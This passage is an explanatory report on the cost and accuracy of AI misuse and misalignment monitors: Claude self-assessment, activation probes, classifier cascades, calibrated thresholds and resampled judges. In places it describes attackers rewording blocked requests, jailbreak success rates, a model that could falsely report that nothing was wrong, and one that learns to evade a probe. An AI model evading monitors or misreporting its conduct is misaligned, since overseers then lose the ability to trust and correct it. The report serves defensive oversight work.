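Cunningham and colleagues also tried ending the prompt with a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information. Their probe then read the activations at the question's last token, which contained the information the model needed to answer. A developer can also let the model write out its answer.

Anthropic has had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user does not see this exchange, and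 the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

The method takes little extra computation because the whole conversation is already in the model's cache when Claude finishes a reply. To make an assessment, the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few output tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that self-assessment added less than 2 percent to the computation on Anthropic's real traffic.

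On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those it had marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so true recall could be higher or lower than 78 percent. If the classifier missed a harmful conversation, the recall figure did not include it, and flagging it presumably counted as a false positive.

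According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied Anthropic's safety rules and wrote sample assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. A second stage of training rewarded Claude for correct formatting, for identifying violations and their categories, and for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. Claude could pick up any blind spot Mythos Preview has, and a test against a similar classifier would not reveal it.

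Self-assessment seems to work on unfamiliar kinds of misuse. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of those cases in testing, and recall on fraud stayed above 80 percent. A probe has no comparable general knowledge and relies on what its labelled examples teach it to find in the activations.

In a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest, again with 1 percent false positives. The top figure is well above Fable 5's 78 percent, so the two presumably come from different sets of conversations. Self-assessment would solve the cost problem for agents that run on cheap models, but a small model may be too weak to recognise the harm in its own conversations.

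Anthropic uses the method mainly to find harmful accounts after the fact. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every evening, and that accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Grouping makes up for much of what the monitor misses in single conversations. If each harmful conversation had an independent 78 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in five such conversations would be more than 99.9 percent. The real chance is lower, since a disguise that works once will often work again. Grouping is also necessary to control false alarms, because a harmless customer with 100 conversations a day would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag.

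Through self-assessment, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues state that other methods had missed some of the large-scale misuse that self-assessment found.

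Self-assessment did much worse when used to block requests live, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent. Attackers can see at once which requests are blocked and reword them until one gets through. A silent flag gives them no such feedback, but the user already has the answer by the time Anthropic acts on it.

### Access and independence

These savings go mainly to whoever runs the watched model. A business that buys access to Claude or Gemini receives text and cannot attach a probe. An outside auditor cannot either unless the developer cooperates. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so every new model needs new probes.

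A business can imitate self-assessment by adding its own question to a cached conversation, but it pays list prices. For the agent on Claude Fable 5.2 with a 90,000-token record, one such question would cost about 1.9 cents, nearly all of it for rereading the cached text. Having a second copy of Fable 5.2 read the record from scratch would cost 74 cents, while using Haiku 5.5 would cost 0.9 cents. Asking after each of 100 steps would cost about 97 cents, compared with 6 cents for Haiku 5.5 with caching. The separate cheap model is therefore the better bargain for the customer. If the agent itself runs on Haiku 5.5, a single question at the end would cost about 7 percent of the agent's bill, a tenth of the cost of using a second copy.

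The other disadvantage is that the monitor is not independent of the model it watches. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt persuasive enough to make Claude give a harmful answer may also persuade it that the answer was fine. A small separate moderation model understands less of the conversation, but it is not the model the attacker persuaded. O'Shei adds that relying on a supplier's self-assessment leaves a company's compliance staff without an independent check, and expects businesses to combine self-assessment with fixed rules that no model can override.

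The objection is sound, but the results at Anthropic show that it doesn't rule out these monitors. Claude often flags conversations in which it has just complied, perhaps because judging a finished exchange is easier than noticing where a request is heading. Probes depend less on the model's cooperation because their score comes from its activations, not from a verdict it writes. They still rely on how the model represents the text, so a disguise that changes how it represents a request can mislead the probe too.

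A monitor's independence from the model matters more when the concern is the model's own conduct. Anthropic uses self-assessment to catch users who misuse Claude, but if Claude were working against its developers, it could report that nothing was wrong. Probes are more useful here, and Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for them is growing, citing Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text gets less information from such a model, but a probe can still inspect the activations.

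Kramár et al. and Cunningham et al. tested their probes on harmful requests from users. Developers can write or collect thousands of such requests, but examples of a model deliberately deceiving its developers are much harder to obtain and label. Training against a probe adds another risk, because a model penalised whenever the probe raises an alarm might learn to misbehave while producing activations that the probe does not flag. OpenAI nevertheless uses activation probes as the first stage of its internal monitoring for misalignment.

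## Cheap screening followed by expensive checks

Probes cost almost nothing to run but miss many disguised requests, while a monitor as capable as the agent can cost 71 percent as much to run as the agent. Developers can combine the two in a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and resolves the clear cases, and an expensive one checks only the rest.

### Two thresholds

The first stage gives each case a score, and the developer sets a lower and an upper threshold. The cascade then follows three rules:

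1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the first stage clears the case.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the first stage flags the case.
3. If the score lies between the thresholds, the case goes to the second stage, which decides.

Some developers drop the second rule, so that the first stage can clear cases but never flag them on its own.

Every case incurs the cost of the first stage, c1. A share of cases, e, also incurs the cost of the second stage, c2. The average cost per case is

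C = c1 + e × c2

For recall, let h be the share of harmful cases that the first stage flags by itself, m the share it escalates, and r the share of those escalated harmful cases that the second stage flags. Then

recall = h + m × r

Since r is at most 1, recall is at most h + m, the share of harmful cases that the first stage does not clear. The second stage cannot catch the others because it never receives them. Developers therefore tend to set the lower threshold so that the first stage clears few harmful cases, even though this sends many harmless cases to the second stage.

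Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, each leaving a 90,000-token record, and 200 of the records contain something harmful. Claude Haiku 5.5 reads every record at 0.9 cents each, and Claude Fable 5.2 reads the ones Haiku escalates at 74 cents each. These are the list prices used earlier, and the detection rates are invented.

| Outcome | Harmful records | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|
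| Haiku clears | 10 | 94,800 |
| Haiku flags | 90 | 100 |
| Haiku escalates | 100 | 4,900 |
| Fable flags, out of those escalated | 90 | 100 |

Haiku escalates 5,000 records, so e is 5 percent and C is 0.9 + 0.05 × 74 = 4.6 cents. The company pays $4,600 a day, compared with $74,000 if Fable read every record. For an agent that costs $1.04 per task, the overhead falls from 71 to 4.4 percent. The cascade flags 180 of the 200 harmful records, a recall of 90 percent. Recall could not have exceeded 95 percent because Haiku cleared 10 of the harmful records. The cascade also flags 200 harmless records, about 0.2 percent of all the harmless ones.

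Fable accounts for $3,700 of the $4,600 daily cost. Halving the number of escalations would save $1,850 a day, while making the first stage free would save only $900. The first stage's cost matters more when it is about a third of the second's, as it was in an early version of Anthropic's cascade.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply, so they could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced this pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing it. The exchange classifier was harder to get past, but it used about 50 percent more compute than the pair. If the pair added about 23 percent to the compute needed to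 run the main model, the exchange classifier would have added about 35 percent.

To reduce compute, they trained two new exchange classifiers and arranged them in a cascade. They built the first stage from a model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second from Haiku 4.5 itself. The first stage escalated about 10 percent of traffic, and only the second stage could refuse a request. Users don't notice an escalation that ends in approval, so the first stage could raise many more false alarms than a classifier that blocks replies directly.

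The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer Haiku model and a more efficient pipeline would have reduced the cost threefold on their own, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. The cost of the first stage limited the cascade's savings. In the formula, with c1 at a third of c2 and e at 10 percent, that stage makes up 77 percent of the total, which matches Anthropic's figure, so escalating fewer cases would have saved little.

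Anthropic therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. With c1 close to zero and 5.5 percent of traffic escalated, the formula predicts about an eighth of the previous compute use. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, so the final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

The second stage also uses the probe's score. For escalated exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of the probe's score (55 percent) and the Haiku classifier's (45 percent). On about 7,000 exchanges from human testing, this kind of average let through fewer harmful replies than either monitor alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the small classifier's were, so the probe and the Haiku classifier probably make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights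 that did best on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

The table lists the four systems in order. A serious failure is an approach that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost relative to original pair | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
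|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1 percent of compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the final system was built to guard.

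The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, which the system scored in the background. Of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reached the second stage and 50 were flagged. Some of the 50 may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05 percent. Anthropic compares this with 0.38 percent for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but the original pair in the table refused only 0.073 percent, so the cascade itself reduced refusals only modestly.

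Human testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, and nobody got all eight questions answered in the required detail. This doesn't show that the final system is safer than the others, because at the original pair's failure rate, testers would have found three or four failures on average in that many attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The payments and questions also changed between rounds. Testers in the bounty programme also found no approach that worked on all eight questions against the earlier cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Still, the results suggest that Anthropic made its checks 40 times cheaper without making them noticeably weaker.

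### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to check the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest. It first gives a one-token verdict, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second prompt differs only in its last instruction, so nearly all of it comes from the cache and most of the extra computation is the reasoning.

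The second stage removed most false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage escalated 93.4 percent of the real dangerous actions, and the second stage blocked about 89 percent of those, for a recall of 83 percent. With only 52 examples, these rates are rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A better first stage would not fix these misses, because the error is in the second stage's verdict.

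Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while paid testers who approved commands by hand stopped less than 14 percent.

### How a weaker classifier can help

A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive stage alone. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both thresholds. The cascade sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash and had a lower overall error than Flash alone. They estimated that it cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

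The improvement is possible because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash missed 9 percent of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and the probe missed only 2 percent, but Flash did better on the disguised attacks. The cascade does well if it uses the probe's verdicts where the probe is more reliable and Flash's elsewhere.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the probe gives 900 very high or very low scores and 100 middling ones. The errors might look like this:

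| Prompts | Probe's errors | Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with extreme probe scores | 9 | 18 |
| 100 with middling probe scores | 30 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 39 | 30 |

The probe makes 39 errors overall and Flash makes 30, but a cascade that sends only the 100 middling prompts to Flash makes 9 + 12 = 21. Sending more prompts to Flash would increase the cost and the number of errors. Kramár and colleagues also found that error rose again once they escalated more than the best share of prompts.

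If 8 percent of prompts go to Flash and the probe is almost free, the formula gives a twelfth of Flash's cost rather than a fiftieth. The difference is probably because the escalated prompts were shorter than average, since some test prompts contained about a million tokens. When lengths vary this much, e should be the share of tokens that the first stage escalates.

The larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though Kramár and colleagues left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. When each model was used alone, Pro missed more attacks than Flash. Kramár and colleagues warn that the margins of error for most of the cascades overlap, so the accuracy gain over Flash is less certain than the cost saving.

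### Thresholds with a guarantee

A second opinion does not always help when the first score is inconclusive. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical report on a wrist scan. Their probe for high-stakes conversations correctly gave the report a low score of 0.05. That was close enough to the middle of the probe's usual range for an uncertainty-based rule to escalate the report to a larger model, which wrongly scored it near 1.

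They instead estimate the value of each escalation:

value = second stage's probability for the correct answer − probe's probability for the correct answer

For the wrist scan, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the larger model gave it almost 0, so the value was −0.95. Nobody knows the correct answer when the system is in use, so Pona and colleagues trained another probe to predict the value from the same activations. They escalate a case only if the predicted value exceeds a threshold.

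To keep escalations within a budget, they set the threshold in four steps:

1. They list candidate thresholds and discard any that another candidate beats on both cost and accuracy in a sample of past cases.
2. They put the rest in order, starting with the one that escalates least.
3. They test each in turn on a separate sample, asking whether its escalation rate could plausibly exceed the budget, and stop at the first that fails.
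4. Among those that passed, they choose the one with the best accuracy on the first sample.

Suppose the budget is 30 percent and the developer accepts a 10 percent risk of choosing a threshold that exceeds it. One candidate threshold escalates 135 of 500 test cases, or 27 percent. If its true rate were 30 percent, a result that low would occur only about 8 percent of the time, so the candidate passes. Another escalates 145 cases, or 29 percent. A result that low would occur about a third of the time at a true rate of 30 percent, so this candidate fails, even though it stayed within the budget on the sample.

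The same procedure can guarantee a level of accuracy and then minimise escalations. Pona and colleagues tested this with a target of at least 80 percent accuracy, again allowing a 10 percent risk of missing it. Over 500 random splits of their data, their method missed the target in 5.6 percent of trials, compared with 43.6 percent for choosing a threshold that had reached 80 percent on past data.

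The more reliable method escalated 45 percent of cases on average, compared with 21 percent for the simpler approach, and in a third of trials it found no threshold it could certify.

The estimates of value also prevent unhelpful checks. When the second stage was a weak model that did worse than the probe on average, the method escalated only about 35 percent of cases, even though its budget allowed 80 percent. A rule that always uses its full budget would have run more than twice as many checks and got worse results.

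The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the past cases used to set the threshold. Last month's traffic is weak evidence about a new type of customer, a new kind of misuse or attackers who have learned what the monitor misses. For example, a threshold certified for the averaged Gemini probe on short prompts would have given almost no protection once users began sending long ones. *D²-Monitor* (2026), which tests probes on a type of language model that refines a whole passage at once, also found that every probe it compared became much less accurate on unfamiliar data.

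Developers also have to choose the right quantity to guarantee. Pona and colleagues used datasets in which half the cases were high-stakes, so 80 percent accuracy was a meaningful target. In the earlier example, where 200 of 100,000 records are harmful, a monitor that clears everything is 99.8 percent accurate. Developers would want to guarantee recall instead, the share of harmful cases the monitor catches, which requires labelled harmful cases. To certify 95 percent recall with the same 10 percent risk, a single threshold would have to catch 45 out of 45 harmful test cases, and for 99 percent, 230 out of 230. Few developers will have that many examples of agents deliberately working against them.

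Calibration doesn't improve the monitor's underlying score either. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that setting a single threshold was a simple and effective way to get a statistical guarantee, but cautions that the quality of the signal limits the monitor's performance. If harmful and harmless cases get similar scores, a developer can guarantee high recall only by escalating or flagging nearly everything.

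### Rules as a free first stage

The first stage can use simple text matching instead of a model. In *StepShield* (2026), Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues tested a cascade that first checks agents' steps against 847 text patterns, such as commands associated with known attacks. This check costs essentially nothing to run and settled 74.2 percent of steps. GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest. At $0.0003 per model call, the cascade cost about 8 cents per thousand steps, compared with 30 cents for sending every step to the model.

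The 74 percent figure counts every step for which the rules' confidence was at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, whether or not the rules were right. They were often wrong on 216 trajectories that Felicia and colleagues held out from development.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Rules, then GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 44.4% |

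The cascade did much worse than the model alone because the rules could flag harmless steps and clear harmful ones without passing them to the model. For 100 trajectories of average length, the cascade saves about 28 cents. If all 100 are harmless, it also produces about 39 more false alarms, and checking even one of them would probably cost more than 28 cents.

The exact rates are uncertain. On a larger set of trajectories, built from the same templates as the rules, the false-positive rate was 19 percent for the rules and 36 percent for the model. Felicia and colleagues consider the separate set more reliable. Language models wrote the trajectories in both sets, so the rules might settle a different share of steps in trajectories from real agents.

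Rules that take almost no compute can still be useful if they are limited to decisions they make reliably. In Claude Code, Anthropic uses rules to clear actions by type, and does not use them to detect harmful intent from the wording of a command. A rule that lets an agent read files may occasionally allow something it shouldn't, but it cannot raise a false alarm.

### When another stage stops paying

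A developer could add one or two more monitors between the cheapest and the most expensive. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested whether longer cascades are worthwhile, using eight language models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each model's answer gets a confidence score, and if the score is too low, the question goes to a more expensive model. The models were answering questions rather than monitoring agents, but the costs work the same way.

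Using two models gave accuracy 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model on the same budget. Allowing more than two gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

Bouchard also derives the best way to divide a budget between stages, which is to set escalation so that an extra dollar spent on it adds the same accuracy at every stage. If an extra dollar of escalation from the first model gained two correct answers and an extra dollar from the second gained one, the developer could get more correct answers for the same money by moving spending to the first. An extra stage is worth adding only if it can match the gain per dollar of the rest of the cascade.

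Extra stages mostly failed this test because the models tended to struggle with the same questions. A low confidence score often meant the question was hard for every model, so the next model got it wrong too. Bouchard checked this explanation with simulated scores that were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's mistakes, but the gain disappeared when they also reflected difficulty shared by all the models.

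Extra checks can help when they use new evidence. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a system that saves computation by stopping agent attempts that are likely to fail. It runs probes at several points in an attempt, so each successive check can use more of the agent's work. In all 24 configurations tested, using several checks saved more computation than using the best single check. The system set a target for overall recall and divided the permitted loss of recall among the checks. Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target. Dividing the permitted loss evenly removed almost all of the savings.

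Monitoring cascades accumulate losses in the same way. If each of three stages can clear cases and passes on or flags 95 percent of the harmful ones it sees, the cascade catches only 86 percent. The possible savings also shrink quickly. Once a probe and one classifier have cut the overhead to about 1 percent, as at Anthropic, adding a third stage can save at most that 1 percent. A third stage is easier to justify if it examines evidence that the earlier stages lacked, such as the files an agent changed, or reduces the number of alerts that people have to review.

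## Running a model several times for a better verdict

A developer who has no new evidence to give another monitor can still run an existing one again. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeated runs on the same input, called resampling, can produce different verdicts. Combining several verdicts on one action reduces the random part of the monitor's error. The developer can also resample the watched model to see how it usually answers a request, which makes an unusual answer easier to spot and replace with a more typical one.

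Resampling the monitor is much cheaper than resampling the agent. In the earlier 100-step example, the Claude Fable 5.2 agent cost about $2.19 and Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored it for about 6 cents. Four extra verdicts at every check would add 2 cents if all five came from a single reading of the record, or 20 cents if each were a separate request that reread the record from the cache. Four extra answers from the agent at every step would add at least $1.60, because each is charged at Fable's output price.

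### Independent errors

Suppose three monitors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Majority vote therefore raises accuracy from 80 to 89.6 percent. Five such monitors would reach 94.2 percent and nine would reach 98 percent.

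The developer can save money by asking for the third verdict only when the first two disagree. That happens in 32 percent of cases, so each case needs an average of 2.32 verdicts instead of 3, and the result is the same. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) similarly argues that sampling the same number of scores for every case wastes samples on easy ones.

Majority voting makes a monitor less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong. If a monitor flags a disguised attack in 40 percent of its runs, a majority of three runs flags it only 35 percent of the time, and a majority of many runs almost never does. Raising an alarm when any of the three runs flags the attack would catch it 78 percent of the time, but would also raise more false alarms.

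### Correlated errors

Many monitors give scores, which a developer can average. Suppose each score has variance σ², a measure of how widely it spreads around its mean, and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent scores and 1 for scores that always rise and fall together. The variance of the average of N scores is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

This follows from the variance of the sum of the N scores, which contains N terms of σ², one for each score, and N × (N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for the covariance of each ordered pair of different scores. Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N².

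The table shows how much of a single score's variance remains.

| Number of scores | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 9 | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.5, five samples leave 60 percent of the variance, and no number of samples leaves less than 50 percent.

Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the samples share. Suppose a harmful action deserves a score of 8, but the agent's false claim that the user approved it leads the monitor to give scores of around 3. Taking more samples then brings the average closer to 3.

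### Repeating one model

Most experiments on resampling use model judges, which score or compare written answers, rather than monitors that watch agents. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave judges 1,753 questions with four answers each. Each judge rated every answer from 1 to 10, and succeeded on a question if the correct answer alone had the highest average score.

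| Judge | Samples | Accuracy | Cost, relative to one GPT-5.4 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |

Eight samples from a small model beat one sample from a large model at about the same price. Three samples gave about 70 percent of the gain. Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the developer pays for the input once. The saving would be greater for agents, whose records are much longer than these questions.

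Part of the improvement came from breaking ties. With GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20 to 4.5 percent of questions. Averaging also gives monitors finer scores, as happened with most monitors in the misuse benchmark. Lail and Markham describe the effect as reducing noise rather than adding new judgment.

When a judge picks one of two answers, repetition helps much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead them. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for a stronger family, MiniMax.

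A single vote from Qwen3-4B was right 61.7 percent of the time. It has 2.4 times as many parameters as the smaller model, so one of its votes should take about half as much computation as five from the smaller model. But size did not help on another test, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77 percent.

Yang and colleagues also found that one of the MiniMax judges changed its verdict in 14.7 percent of cases when they swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the judge five times with the answers in the same order would not remove this bias, but asking once in each order would expose it.

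Resampling the watched model can fail for the same reason. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers were versions of the same one on 40 percent of the questions when compared by wording, and on 79 percent when compared by meaning. On such questions, the spread of answers cannot show whether the model is wrong. Sampling tokens much more randomly lowered the 40 percent figure only to 38.

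Training models to give answers people prefer seems to make their repeated answers more alike. In two versions of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers matched on 1 percent of questions before this kind of training and on 28.5 percent after it. But the figure was only 5.5 percent for a trained Llama model and 1 percent for a Mistral one, so a developer would have to measure it for each model it monitors. Resampling can expose an agent that misbehaves occasionally, but if the agent would take the same harmful action every time, that action won't look unusual.

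### Different models, similar mistakes

Using monitors from different developers may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

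*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, and also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51 percent. A monitor may therefore be lenient towards a model that resembles it.

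The variance formula can convert correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

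On one dataset, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the panel's best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Some of these errors may be a matter of convention, since the correct label was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagree on such questions. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

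Larger panels had similar trouble. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that adding more members to a panel of 32 could improve it only slightly, and that the choice of members mattered more than their number.

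Even a judge with a different design can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text. Three ordinary language models repeated 96 percent of its most confident errors, compared with about 50 percent expected if errors were independent. Cascades that began with Jev saved money but were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. The Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash complemented each other better, so a developer has to test each combination.

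For two monitors, a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much difference correlation makes. If the monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful actions, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 percent of harmful actions, and the developer investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If their errors were independent, 4 percent of harmful actions would escape both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, about 10 percent would escape. The pair would then do no better than a single monitor that misses 10 percent, and would probably raise more false alarms. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower the share that escapes to 8 percent, while halving each monitor's miss rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36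 would lower it to 4 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in an experiment where 15 open-weight models had to tell true claims from false ones. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

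Panels do much better on problems with many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026), four models from different developers each answered 30 competition mathematics problems once. Their most common answer was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. Errors were modestly less correlated across families (0.47) than within one model (0.68). The panel also benefited because models that fail at mathematics tend to produce different wrong numbers, so the right answer can win with only two votes.

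When monitors must label an action either "harmful" or "harmless", any two that are wrong about it give the same wrong answer. Results on mathematics, where wrong answers can differ from one another, therefore probably overstate what a panel of monitors can do.

### Three ways to spend the money

At the list prices used earlier, one reading of a 90,000-token record and a 500-token verdict would cost the following.

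| Option | Cost per record |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, one verdict | 0.9 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, eight verdicts from one reading | 1.1 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, one verdict each | 1.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, one verdict | 18.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2, one verdict | 74 cents |

Extra verdicts from the same monitor are the cheapest option, and a few are usually worth buying if the monitor gives scores. A second model doubles the cost because it has to read the record itself. It is worth adding if tests on labelled cases show that it catches what the first one misses, but a different brand is weak evidence of that. In the table, one Sonnet reading costs as much as 20 Haiku readings. Sonnet is still the better choice if Haiku consistently misreads the cases that matter, since all 20 readings would probably contain the same error.

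Before paying for any of these, a developer should improve the prompt. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the judge's prompt about what to look for, which raised GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) similarly finds that, for monitors, a good prompt for a competent model helps more than a second model family.

Some panels improve with size. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), accuracy on two tasks peaked with five to eight judges. A panel can also make sense when the developer has no labelled cases to identify the best single model. But several weak judges together are not necessarily as good as a strong one. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) compared panels of five small models with panels of five frontier models and found that the small ones cost 97 percent less but did not reach equivalent decisions.

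A developer could run two cheap monitors on everything and pay for a stronger one only when they disagree. This would catch many random errors, but errors that both monitors make would never reach the stronger one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that models can all fail together more often than correlations between pairs of them suggest. On open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, the usual calculation underestimated the rate of these shared failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

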